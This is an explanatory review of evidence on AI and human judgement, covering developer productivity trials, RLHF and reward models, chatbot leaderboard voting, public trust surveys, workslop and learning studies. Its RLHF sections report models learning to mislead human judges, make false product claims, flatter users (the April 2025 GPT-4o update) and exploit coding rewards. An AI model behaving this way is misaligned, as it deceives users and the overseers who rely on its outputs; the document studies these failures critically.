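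The developers had logged the time for each task themselves, so their overall impression was contradicted by their own records. The trial is therefore good evidence that people can think they saved time when they actually lost it. It is much narrower evidence about AI's effect on productivity, because the developers knew their projects unusually well and the projects had strict standards. Becker and colleagues also warned that later models might speed up the same people on the same work.

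That now seems to have happened. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why the results are hard to interpret in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect.

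The true time saving was probably larger, because the developers who expected most from AI often stayed out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some people from taking part. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their hours hard to count. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models bring "material acceleration".

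Developers who say that AI makes them faster are therefore probably right today, but they may be wrong about how much. In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold increase in speed. They reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, 1.4 to 2 times, perhaps because AI leads people to take on tasks that are quick but not very important. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also looked at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. A threefold gain in speed would mean 67% less time per task, far more than the second trial found. But that trial missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so the difference does not measure overconfidence.

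Evidence from whole organisations also shows gains, but not all of them reach the finished product. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Coding productivity rose, but software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, the delay came from review, as colleagues took longer to check the code, commented more and sent a larger share back for revision. A developer who judges the tool by how quickly it produces code will miss this extra time because colleagues do the reviewing.

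## What happens when human approval trains and ranks AI systems

Developers use people's judgements of AI answers to train new models, and public websites use them to rank models. If the judges often miss an error, that error can spread to answers that millions of other people receive.

### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers train a program called a *reward model* to predict these choices by scoring answers to a given prompt. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the engineers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. They usually subtract a penalty from the score if the language model drifts far from its starting point, because the reward model is less reliable on text unlike the answers it learned from.

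Reward models typically use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of two answers, the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the judges' choices as closely as possible.

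The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Suppose that judges compare a plain, correct answer with a polished one that contains an error. Those who spot the error always choose the correct answer, and 80% of those who miss it choose the polished one. If 70% miss it, the wrong answer gets 56% of the votes (0.7 × 0.8), and the reward model learns to score it about 0.24 points higher. RLHF will then make answers like it more common. If only 40% miss the error, the wrong answer gets 32% of the votes and scores about 0.75 points lower. RLHF can work with imperfect judges, but in this example it rewards the error once more than 62.5% of them miss it. That is plausible on hard questions, since ordinary users' confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

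Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, point out that a vote records which answer a judge preferred but not why. They built a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI", and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. GPT-4.1 usually preferred answers without the word when the content was otherwise similar. Even so, RLHF raised the share of answers containing it from 19% to 100%, because the word tended to appear in the better answers. Length or bold text could spread the same way.

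### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

The best-known experiment on this problem is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which people judged answers that small models gave before and after RLHF. On the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after seeing the model's choice and argument. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it.

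After RLHF, judges approved 65.1% of the models' wrong answers to reading questions, up from 41.0%, and 47.9% of their wrong programs, up from 29.6%. Wen and colleagues report these rises as 24.1% and 18.3%, but those figures are percentage points, and the relative rise was about 60% on both tasks. The models hardly became more accurate. A reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, produced a similar rise on the reading questions, from 46.7% to 70.2%.

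Judges worked at least as hard on the answers from the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions with or without the training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained reading model made up more plausible evidence and gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but often passed the few simple tests the students wrote.

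Later work casts doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code behind the experiment. During training, the software had cut the reading passages so short that the language model lacked the information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model never saw the passages. The language model therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could raise its score only by sounding more convincing.

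Fluri, Chandna and Carroll then gave the full passages to both programs and switched to a newer model that could handle longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the missing text explains most of the difference. But they corrected only one of the three versions of the experiment and did not repeat the part with human judges.

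Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that cutting long texts is common in such training, and that real judges rarely have time to check a long document. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a warning, since the human judges had the passages in front of them and the trained models fooled them more often. But the result applies to training in which the reward comes from a judge who cannot see the evidence, which good developers try to avoid.

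Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found a similar effect in a simulated shop. They used RLHF to reward a small model, Llama-3-8b, for the immediate satisfaction of the shoppers it advised. They then counted how often it claimed that a product had the feature the shopper wanted.

| What the model knew about the feature | Claimed it before RLHF | Claimed it after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
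| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The test contained equal numbers of the three cases, so the product information supported about 73% of the model's positive claims before training and 39% afterwards. After training, a shopper who was told that a phone had 5G had much less reason to believe it. The model's own probabilities suggested that it could still judge which features the products had, but that its claims mostly no longer reflected those judgments.

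### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were geared too much towards pleasing users. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April.

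The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. User ratings therefore probably contributed, but OpenAI did not measure their effect separately.

Approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the automatic tests looked good, though none of the company's release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user tests go well.

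User feedback also helped OpenAI see the problem within days of the release. But it is fairly easy to notice when a chatbot suddenly starts flattering people. If training on approval made factual errors more convincing, users would have much more trouble noticing them.

### What wins votes on public sites

Voting sites apply the Bradley–Terry formula to whole models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes one such site, Chatbot Arena, where a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and then picks one, declares a tie or rejects both. The visitor learns the models' names only after voting. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model, on a scale where a 100-point lead means the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the votes between the two.

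Companies advertise these ratings, so they have a reason to train models to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model that it had customised to appeal to human voters. The site tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Votes carry information about actual competence. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model, and people compared the assistants blind in October 2026. The assistants that people rated higher tended to do better on capability tests (a rank correlation of 0.73). But the longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes that had a winner. It won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

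Some of this preference was sensible. The lowest-rated assistant's median answer was 473 characters long, and about a fifth of its answers were under 150 characters, which is too short for many questions.

Huang and colleagues then gave each agent the votes on its own assistant and three more days to improve it. The ratings of eight of the ten assistants rose relative to a reference model from Nvidia, even after an adjustment for style. Their scores on capability tests barely changed, and those changes had no clear relationship with the changes in ratings. The assistant with the largest gain, 172 points, had increased its median answer length from 61 tokens to 508. Another gained 98 points without writing longer answers, so voters were not rewarding length alone. They may also have noticed real improvements that the tests missed, since most of the tests measure one skill in a fixed format.

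The French government runs a similar site called Compar:IA. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 127,092 of its French-language votes on 116 models, taking account of which model wrote each answer and 13 features of its presentation. The most stable correlates of winning were bold text and varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words in each stretch of 50. A lead of one standard deviation in vocabulary went with 16.8% better odds of winning, and the same lead in bold text with 11.0% better odds. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with the lead would win about 54% of the votes for vocabulary and 53% for bold text.

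Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning a user's vote after a single prompt, but only 3.1% higher odds after several. The figures for vocabulary were much closer, at 16.2% and 13.7%. People may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of what a model can do. However, users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

### Style control

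Chatbot Arena now adjusts its ratings for style by default. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method, which adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula. For length alone it becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B + *γz*)), where *z* = (*L*_A − *L*_B) / (*L*_A + *L*_B)

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the ratings of the two models, *L*_A and *L*_B are the lengths of their answers, and *γ* is how strongly voters prefer longer answers, which the site estimates from the votes. Because the difference in length is divided by the total length, a gap of 20 tokens gives a *z* of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Further terms cover headings, lists and bold text, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a version that adds emoji and emotional tone.

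On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. The new order is better only if style is a bias rather than part of an answer's quality.

Good evidence suggests that voters sometimes reward mere appearance. Compar:IA's own account, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. *Search Arena* (2025) studied votes on chatbots that search the web and cite sources. Voters favoured answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) helped almost as much as ones that supported the claim (0.29).

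But a longer answer can also be more complete, and headings can make it easier to use, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In the French data, code blocks were associated with more votes on programming tasks and fewer on writing tasks, as one would expect if voters liked formatting that served a purpose. Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the rankings with seven tests of capability. Adjusting for formatting made the ranking agree slightly less with each of the seven, although chance could explain each difference.

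Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and testing the effect of formatting by varying it at random while keeping the content the same. Until someone runs that test, the unadjusted ranking is the better record of what people preferred. Someone who needs accurate answers should give accuracy tests more weight than either ranking.

### Rewarding work that passes a check

Developers can avoid relying on approval when a program can check the work. Wen and colleagues also trained their models with a reward for actual correctness. The models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled judges far less often.

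The check has to be thorough, though. In the main programming experiment, the researchers imitated a person's quick check by basing the reward on only the two easiest tests for each problem, which led to the misleading programs. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, also discusses models that learned to exploit the rewards on coding tasks. Proof checkers, which now verify AI proofs of major mathematical results, are much harder to cheat because they examine every step, but no such program exists for medical advice or cover letters.

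### Giving judges more to go on

Giving the judge more information helps when a program cannot check the work. The clearest example is the corrected reading experiment, where training taught the model little until the judge was given the passages, and then made it much more accurate. However, that judge was a reward model, and the evidence about human judges is more mixed.

*SocialArena* (2026) gave people detailed criteria for comparing role-played conversations and required a reason for every choice. The longer answer won only 51% of the time. But the median difference in length was three tokens, so even people who preferred longer answers would have had little difference to notice.

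*SciArena* (2025) collected votes on answers about scientific literature. These votes depended less on length and number of citations than votes on general sites, and voters favoured answers whose citations matched the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no significant effect of length in the same data. SciArena had put all the answers into a standard format, which may partly explain these results. In *OmniScientist* (2025), by contrast, the number of citations had an almost decisive effect when people compared literature reviews, especially when one review had far fewer than the other.

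AI can help judges too. Wen and colleagues cite work by McAleese and others in which AI critics helped people catch bugs in code, and work by Khan and others in which debates between models led to more truthful answers. They add that researchers have seldom tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. They also tested an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at identifying bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the models from their experiment.

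Letting an AI system do all the judging may just reproduce human taste. In RSI Arena, people's ratings most closely matched scores on WildBench, a test in which a language model judges chat answers (a correlation of 0.95), and had almost no relationship with scores on a mathematics competition (0.10). *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of performance. AI criticism is easier to trust when it points to a particular line of code or a missing source, because the human judge can then check whether the criticism is right.

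## Surveys of what people say they trust and how they use AI

More people use AI for information every year, and most users say they trust the answers, but the public as a whole is much warier. The broadest recent evidence is the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, which covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the UK and the US. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each country between 14 August and 28 September 2026, according to a reading note in fg-zettelkasten (2026), an online research notebook.

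| In the past week | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a standalone AI tool such as ChatGPT | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Used AI to get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Used AI for news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

The 38% averages all nine countries, and the other figures average the six that took part every year.

Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 75% of those who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. The figure was 76% for advice and 72% for news. Asked why they use AI, 64% cited faster and easier answers, while only 21% said they got more reliable information from it than from other sources.

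The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that 50% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they trusted them. The difference between this figure and the 75% doesn't show that trust grew, because the two surveys asked different groups. People who take a question to a chatbot have already decided that it is worth asking, whereas search engines show AI answers to people whether or not they chose to use AI. Neither survey checked the answers, so the results don't show whether people were right to trust or distrust them.

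Attitudes to AI journalism barely changed between 2025 and 2026, while use grew. In both years, 12% of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. The share comfortable with news made by AI with some human oversight was 21% in 2025 and 19% in 2026, a difference too small to be meaningful in surveys of this kind.

### Following the links

Chatbots and search summaries often link to their sources, so readers can check the answers. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search said they always or often clicked the links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

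The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) draws on a separate survey. Across 27 countries and territories, only 9% of people used chatbots for news, and roughly four in ten of those users said they always or often clicked through to the original news source. That is 4% of everyone surveyed, compared with 19% who said they always or often clicked through from a search engine. Chatbot users were also more likely than search users to say they clicked to verify the news.

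*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) gives a lower figure, with one in four ChatGPT users saying they click through to links. That figure comes from a study by the polling firm Ipsos for a British publishers' association, whose members lose readers when users don't click through.

People may also click on sources less often than they say. In the experiment with the fictional model Theta, most participants never opened a source, but they were answering a researcher's questions and had less reason to care about the answers than if the questions had been their own. Researchers would need something like browsing records to find out what people do outside surveys and experiments.

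### What Americans say

AP-NORC (2026), a research centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,036 American adults between 29 July and 10 August 2026, with funding from the nonprofit USAFacts. It found that 11% used chatbots daily, up from 6% in 2024. The rise is probably real, because the margin of error is 4.1 percentage points for the whole sample and narrower for percentages this small.

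Respondents remained sceptical, though slightly less than before. About half (49%) had little or no confidence in the accuracy of information from AI chatbots and AI search results. More than half (52%) expected AI to do society more harm than good over the next decade, while 14% expected the opposite. But 46% thought AI would make complicated information or problems easier to understand. People can believe this and still doubt AI's accuracy, because an explanation can be both easy to follow and wrong.

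Only 37% said it was easy to know whether information is true, while 62% said it was easy to tell fact from opinion. This suggests that many adults know they would struggle to check what they read. Those who find checking easy may be good at it or just overconfident. The question covered information of every kind, and the 37% figure has changed little since 2024, so it is not evidence that chatbots have made the truth harder to find.

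Estimates of how many people use AI vary widely with the question. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports polling by the research group Epoch AI and Ipsos in which 19% of American adults used AI at least six days a week in August 2026, up from 8% in March. AP-NORC's figure is 11%, but it covers only daily use of chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's online panels, daily use averaged 28% across six countries, but such panels tend to contain too many well-educated people, who use AI more.

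People can also read AI text without noticing it. In a Pew Research Center survey from late August 2026, 59% of American adults said they saw AI summaries in search results often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier, and 9% were not sure how often they saw them (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Eddy points out that the summaries may have become more common, or people may have got better at spotting them.

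### Workers who do not check

Workers show the widest gap between stated distrust of AI and reported use of it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. University of Melbourne researchers carried out the work between November 2024 and January 2025, and the university and KPMG, an accounting and consulting group, paid for it.

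In a global study, 54% of people were wary of trusting AI and 46% were willing to trust it. The wary group includes people who were merely unsure, so the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* overstates the result when it describes more than half of people as "unwilling to trust AI".

The study also drew on more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. The New Times reports that 66% said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. More than half also avoided revealing that they had used AI, as one would expect given the disclosure penalty.

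If both percentages applied to the same group, at least 20% would be wary of AI and also rely on it unchecked, because 66% rely on it unchecked and only 46% are not wary. The real overlap among workers who use AI may be smaller, since users tend to trust it more than non-users do.

The 66% is also hard to interpret because it doesn't measure how often people skipped the check or what kind of work they skipped it on. Sending an unchecked reworded email is usually less risky than sending an unchecked contract. The 56% is more worrying, although it includes only mistakes that people discovered and blamed on AI.

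### Distrusting AI but accepting its answer

Separating users from non-users resolves part of the contradiction. In the Reuters Institute's survey on chatbots and news, 20% of people trusted news from chatbots. The figure was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. These figures imply that about one person in nine was a user, so most of the people who didn't trust news from chatbots didn't use them. Using chatbots may build trust, but people who already trust them are also more likely to use them, and a single survey can't separate the two effects. Britain is an extreme case, with 6% trusting answers from chatbots and 4% using them for news, according to Press Gazette.

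A survey question about trust in "AI" also covers much more than whether its answers are right. Gillespie and colleagues found people more sceptical about the safety, security and ethical use of AI than about its technical ability to give helpful output. Someone who fears for their job and their privacy can still trust a chatbot to explain how to descale a kettle.

Even people who doubt the answers can sensibly accept most of them. If a check would always catch a mistake, it is worth making only when

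chance the answer is wrong × cost of acting on a wrong answer > cost of checking

Suppose a user thinks one AI answer in ten is wrong and needs five minutes to check each one. If acting on a wrong answer would waste 20 minutes, accepting an answer unchecked wastes two minutes on average, so checking isn't worthwhile. If a wrong answer would waste a working day of 480 minutes, the average loss is 48 minutes, and checking is worthwhile. Many people in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey described a similar approach, saying they verified AI answers on subjects such as health and politics.

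Distrusting AI in general also doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were barely more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, so a user who expects one answer in ten to be wrong may still accept every mistake.

Knowledge of AI seems to raise trust in one survey and lower it in another. Gillespie and colleagues found that people with AI training reported more trust in AI and more knowledge of it. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey tested knowledge with a bank of 52 true-or-false statements. According to fg-zettelkasten's summary, people who scored higher were more aware of AI tools, but among people with similar awareness, the higher scorers used and trusted AI slightly less, mainly because they knew more about its limitations. The results may differ because training brings familiarity and confidence, while high scorers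 on a test also include people who have learned where the tools fail.

### Confidence and critical thinking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information. The participants described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work, and reported whether they had thought critically each time and how much effort it took. Asking about particular pieces of work avoids some of the vagueness of questions about AI in general.

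Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. This fits the idea that people need some knowledge of a subject before they can question an answer about it.

The survey doesn't show that trusting AI makes people think less. Workers may trust AI most on the tasks it does best, where checking its work less would be a reasonable way to save effort. The researchers also didn't mark the work, so they couldn't tell whether the workers who reported more critical thinking caught more mistakes. People are also bad at reporting their own thinking. A worker who glanced at a draft and found nothing wrong may sincerely remember evaluating it.

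### Workslop

A worker who passes on AI output unchecked may leave the checking to a colleague. In September 2025, BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online about workslop, AI work that only looks finished. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, 40% had received some in the past month. BetterUp, a training and coaching company (Coacci, 2025), advertises its own platform as a remedy on the page that presents the results, which is a reason for caution about the figures.

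In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 53% of employees admitted sending workslop at least some of the time. That is more than the 40% who reported receiving it, although the 40% figure covers only one month. According to The Decoder, 40% of workslop came from co-workers, 18% went from staff to managers and 16% went from managers to staff.

Particle.news' *Survey Quantifies AI 'Workslop' Draining Productivity and Trust* reports that about half of recipients saw the sender as less creative, capable and reliable, and 42% trusted the sender less. These recipients also thought the work was bad, and a colleague who sends unusable work can expect to lose some standing however they produced it. The survey therefore measured something different from the disclosure experiments, in which people rated identical work lower when they learned that AI was involved.

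BetterUp based its cost figures on respondents' own estimates that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop and that each case took 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with. It puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people, 4,000 of whom would be affected.

These estimates are hard to reconcile. If an employee's time is worth $50 an hour, $186 a month pays for less than four hours, or about two cases. Two cases would make up 15.4% of the work someone receives only if that person received about 13 pieces of work a month, and many office workers get more than that in a week. Respondents may have counted every sloppy email when they estimated the share, but only the worst cases when they estimated the time.

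Recipients also had to judge whether AI had made the work. Most readers are poor at this, so some of the workslop they reported was probably a colleague's own bad writing. The survey must also have missed cases where a worker received a polished report and never noticed a serious error in it.

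## Studies of students and other learners after AI help is removed

Surveys can record that people let AI do part of their work, but researchers have to take the AI away to measure whether those people can still do it themselves. The results also bear on people's ability to check AI work, because someone who never learned to solve a problem will struggle to notice a wrong solution. Most participants were still learning, so the results mainly concern the failure to develop skills rather than the loss of existing ones (deskilling).

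### Performance and learning

Psychologists distinguished performance from learning long before chatbots existed. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as what an observer can measure during practice or straight after it, and learning as a relatively permanent change that people still show later and can use in new situations. In one experiment, two groups practised climbing a ladder. The group that got more rest climbed more rungs during training, but the group that got less rest had caught up by a later test. An instructor who watched only the training would have underestimated how much the second group was learning.

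Learning and performance during practice can even move in opposite directions, since the conditions that cause the most errors in practice often produce the most learning. Fan (2026) connects this to AI in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Recalling a method, noticing a mistake and correcting it all feel like a struggle, but they are part of how people learn. An assistant that does these things for people may keep them from learning.

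AI also makes practice scores harder to interpret, because the model may have done some of the work. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), a randomised study of courses in game theory and Python, found that students who used an AI assistant tended to get higher assignment scores even if they used it mainly to collect answers. Fan describes another experiment, with 117 people, in which ChatGPT improved essay scores but made no detectable difference to how much the writers learned. Good homework, like a polished cover letter, now takes less effort to produce and is therefore weaker evidence of ability.

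### A trial in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils practised on set problems and then took an exam without notes, books or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems.

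During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had a plain chat interface running GPT-4, and others had a GPT-4 tutor with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Adding the estimated effects to the average of the classes without AI gives these scores out of 100:

| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
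| GPT-4 tutor giving hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils who used plain GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17%, or 5.4 points, lower in the exam. Pupils who used the tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. The tutor seems to have prevented the harm, but it didn't help pupils learn more than they would have from a textbook.

The tutor gave hints and was also more accurate than plain GPT-4, as teachers had supplied it with correct solutions and lists of common mistakes. Plain GPT-4 had neither, and it was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems. Even so, copying answers seems to have harmed pupils' exam results more than being taught faulty methods did. Pupils with plain GPT-4 mostly just asked for the answer, and where it tended to make errors of logic, their practice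 scores were lower but their scores on the matching exam questions showed no clear effect.

Newer models would get far more of these problems right. Practice scores would then rise further, but pupils would have even less reason to work through a problem themselves.

The pupils did not notice the effect on their learning. Those who had used plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those who had used the tutor thought they had done significantly better. Pupils who rely on these impressions have no reason to change how they study. The pupils took the exam at the end of each session, so the trial measured what they had learned minutes earlier and did not test longer-term learning.

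### Fractions with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. The researchers gave the assistant, GPT-5, the correct solution to every maths problem, so wrong answers from it cannot explain the maths results.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked on 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar and the rest worked alone. The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems. Those who had been given GPT-5 solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

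Part of this gap came from how the researchers chose whom to analyse. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, they removed anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People in the AI group could pass this test by typing "answer?" to the AI, so most of that group's weakest members stayed in the analysis, while the control group lost its weakest members. Together with an attention check, the test removed only 6 of 191 people from the AI group, compared with 43 of 163 from the control group.

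Liu and colleagues corrected the problem in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. They excluded 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, down from 0.45 in the first experiment. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but chance could explain that difference. The evidence that AI made people give up on maths is therefore weaker than the evidence that it lowered their scores.

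A third experiment, with 201 people, used reading questions from practice material for a US college entrance exam. Participants who had been given access to AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

The losses in the second experiment were concentrated among people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers.

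| How people used the AI | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| Control group, no AI available | n/a | 77% |

People chose how to use the AI, so we can't conclude from the table that asking for answers does damage and asking for hints does not. Those who ignored the AI did much better than the control group, although neither group used AI, probably because people who were good at fractions saw no need for help. The groups had similar scores on the initial test, but it had only three easy problems and could have missed such differences. People who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker or less interested from the beginning.

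All three experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and in the fraction experiments participants' pay did not depend on correct answers. Participants who had just lost a helpful tool and had nothing to gain may not have bothered with the last three problems. A trial by Barcaui with 120 people, which Fan summarises, provides some evidence of longer-lasting harm. Those who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

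### Programmers and puzzle-solvers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. According to Fan, those who had AI help scored 17% lower (0.74 standard deviations) on a later quiz than those who didn't, and did not finish the task significantly faster. Engineers who engaged with the AI's code tended to retain what they learned, while those who delegated the work tended to lose it, but here too the engineers had chosen their own approach.

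*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harm extended to reading code and finding faults in it, which engineers need to do to check AI-written code. Most other experiments on learning test whether people can solve problems themselves, which is less direct evidence of whether they can spot someone else's mistakes.

In an experiment Wu and colleagues published in September 2026, 124 people solved puzzles by putting six objects in the right order. Everyone worked alone at first. During the next 20 minutes, some could buy help, at either a low or a higher price. Each purchase revealed the correct position of one object, supplied by a simulation that never made a mistake. Finally, everyone worked alone again.

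All three groups improved, and in the final phase they were equally accurate. People who had been offered cheap help took longer, about 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for those offered none. The number of correct objects per minute, which combines speed and accuracy, rose by 1.32 in the cheap-help group and by 1.95 in the group without help. That difference could fairly easily be due to chance, so the randomised comparison gives only weak evidence of harm.

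People who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more. Once the researchers accounted for this, the number of requests was not clearly related to improvement. This is a correlation, but it suggests that asking for help late may do little harm. Scores achieved with help overestimated how well people later did alone, so an employer who judged a trainee by assisted work would overestimate what the trainee could do without help.

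### Trials in which AI users learned more

An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes a spring 2025 experiment in which 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half could use AI, in practice ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Everyone then took a test without AI. A week later, they took a second test and wrote a second essay, both unannounced.

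Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. Contractor and Reyes put the gain at 0.27 standard deviations in the July 2026 version of the paper. A week later, the students who had been allowed AI were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead and wrote somewhat better essays without help.

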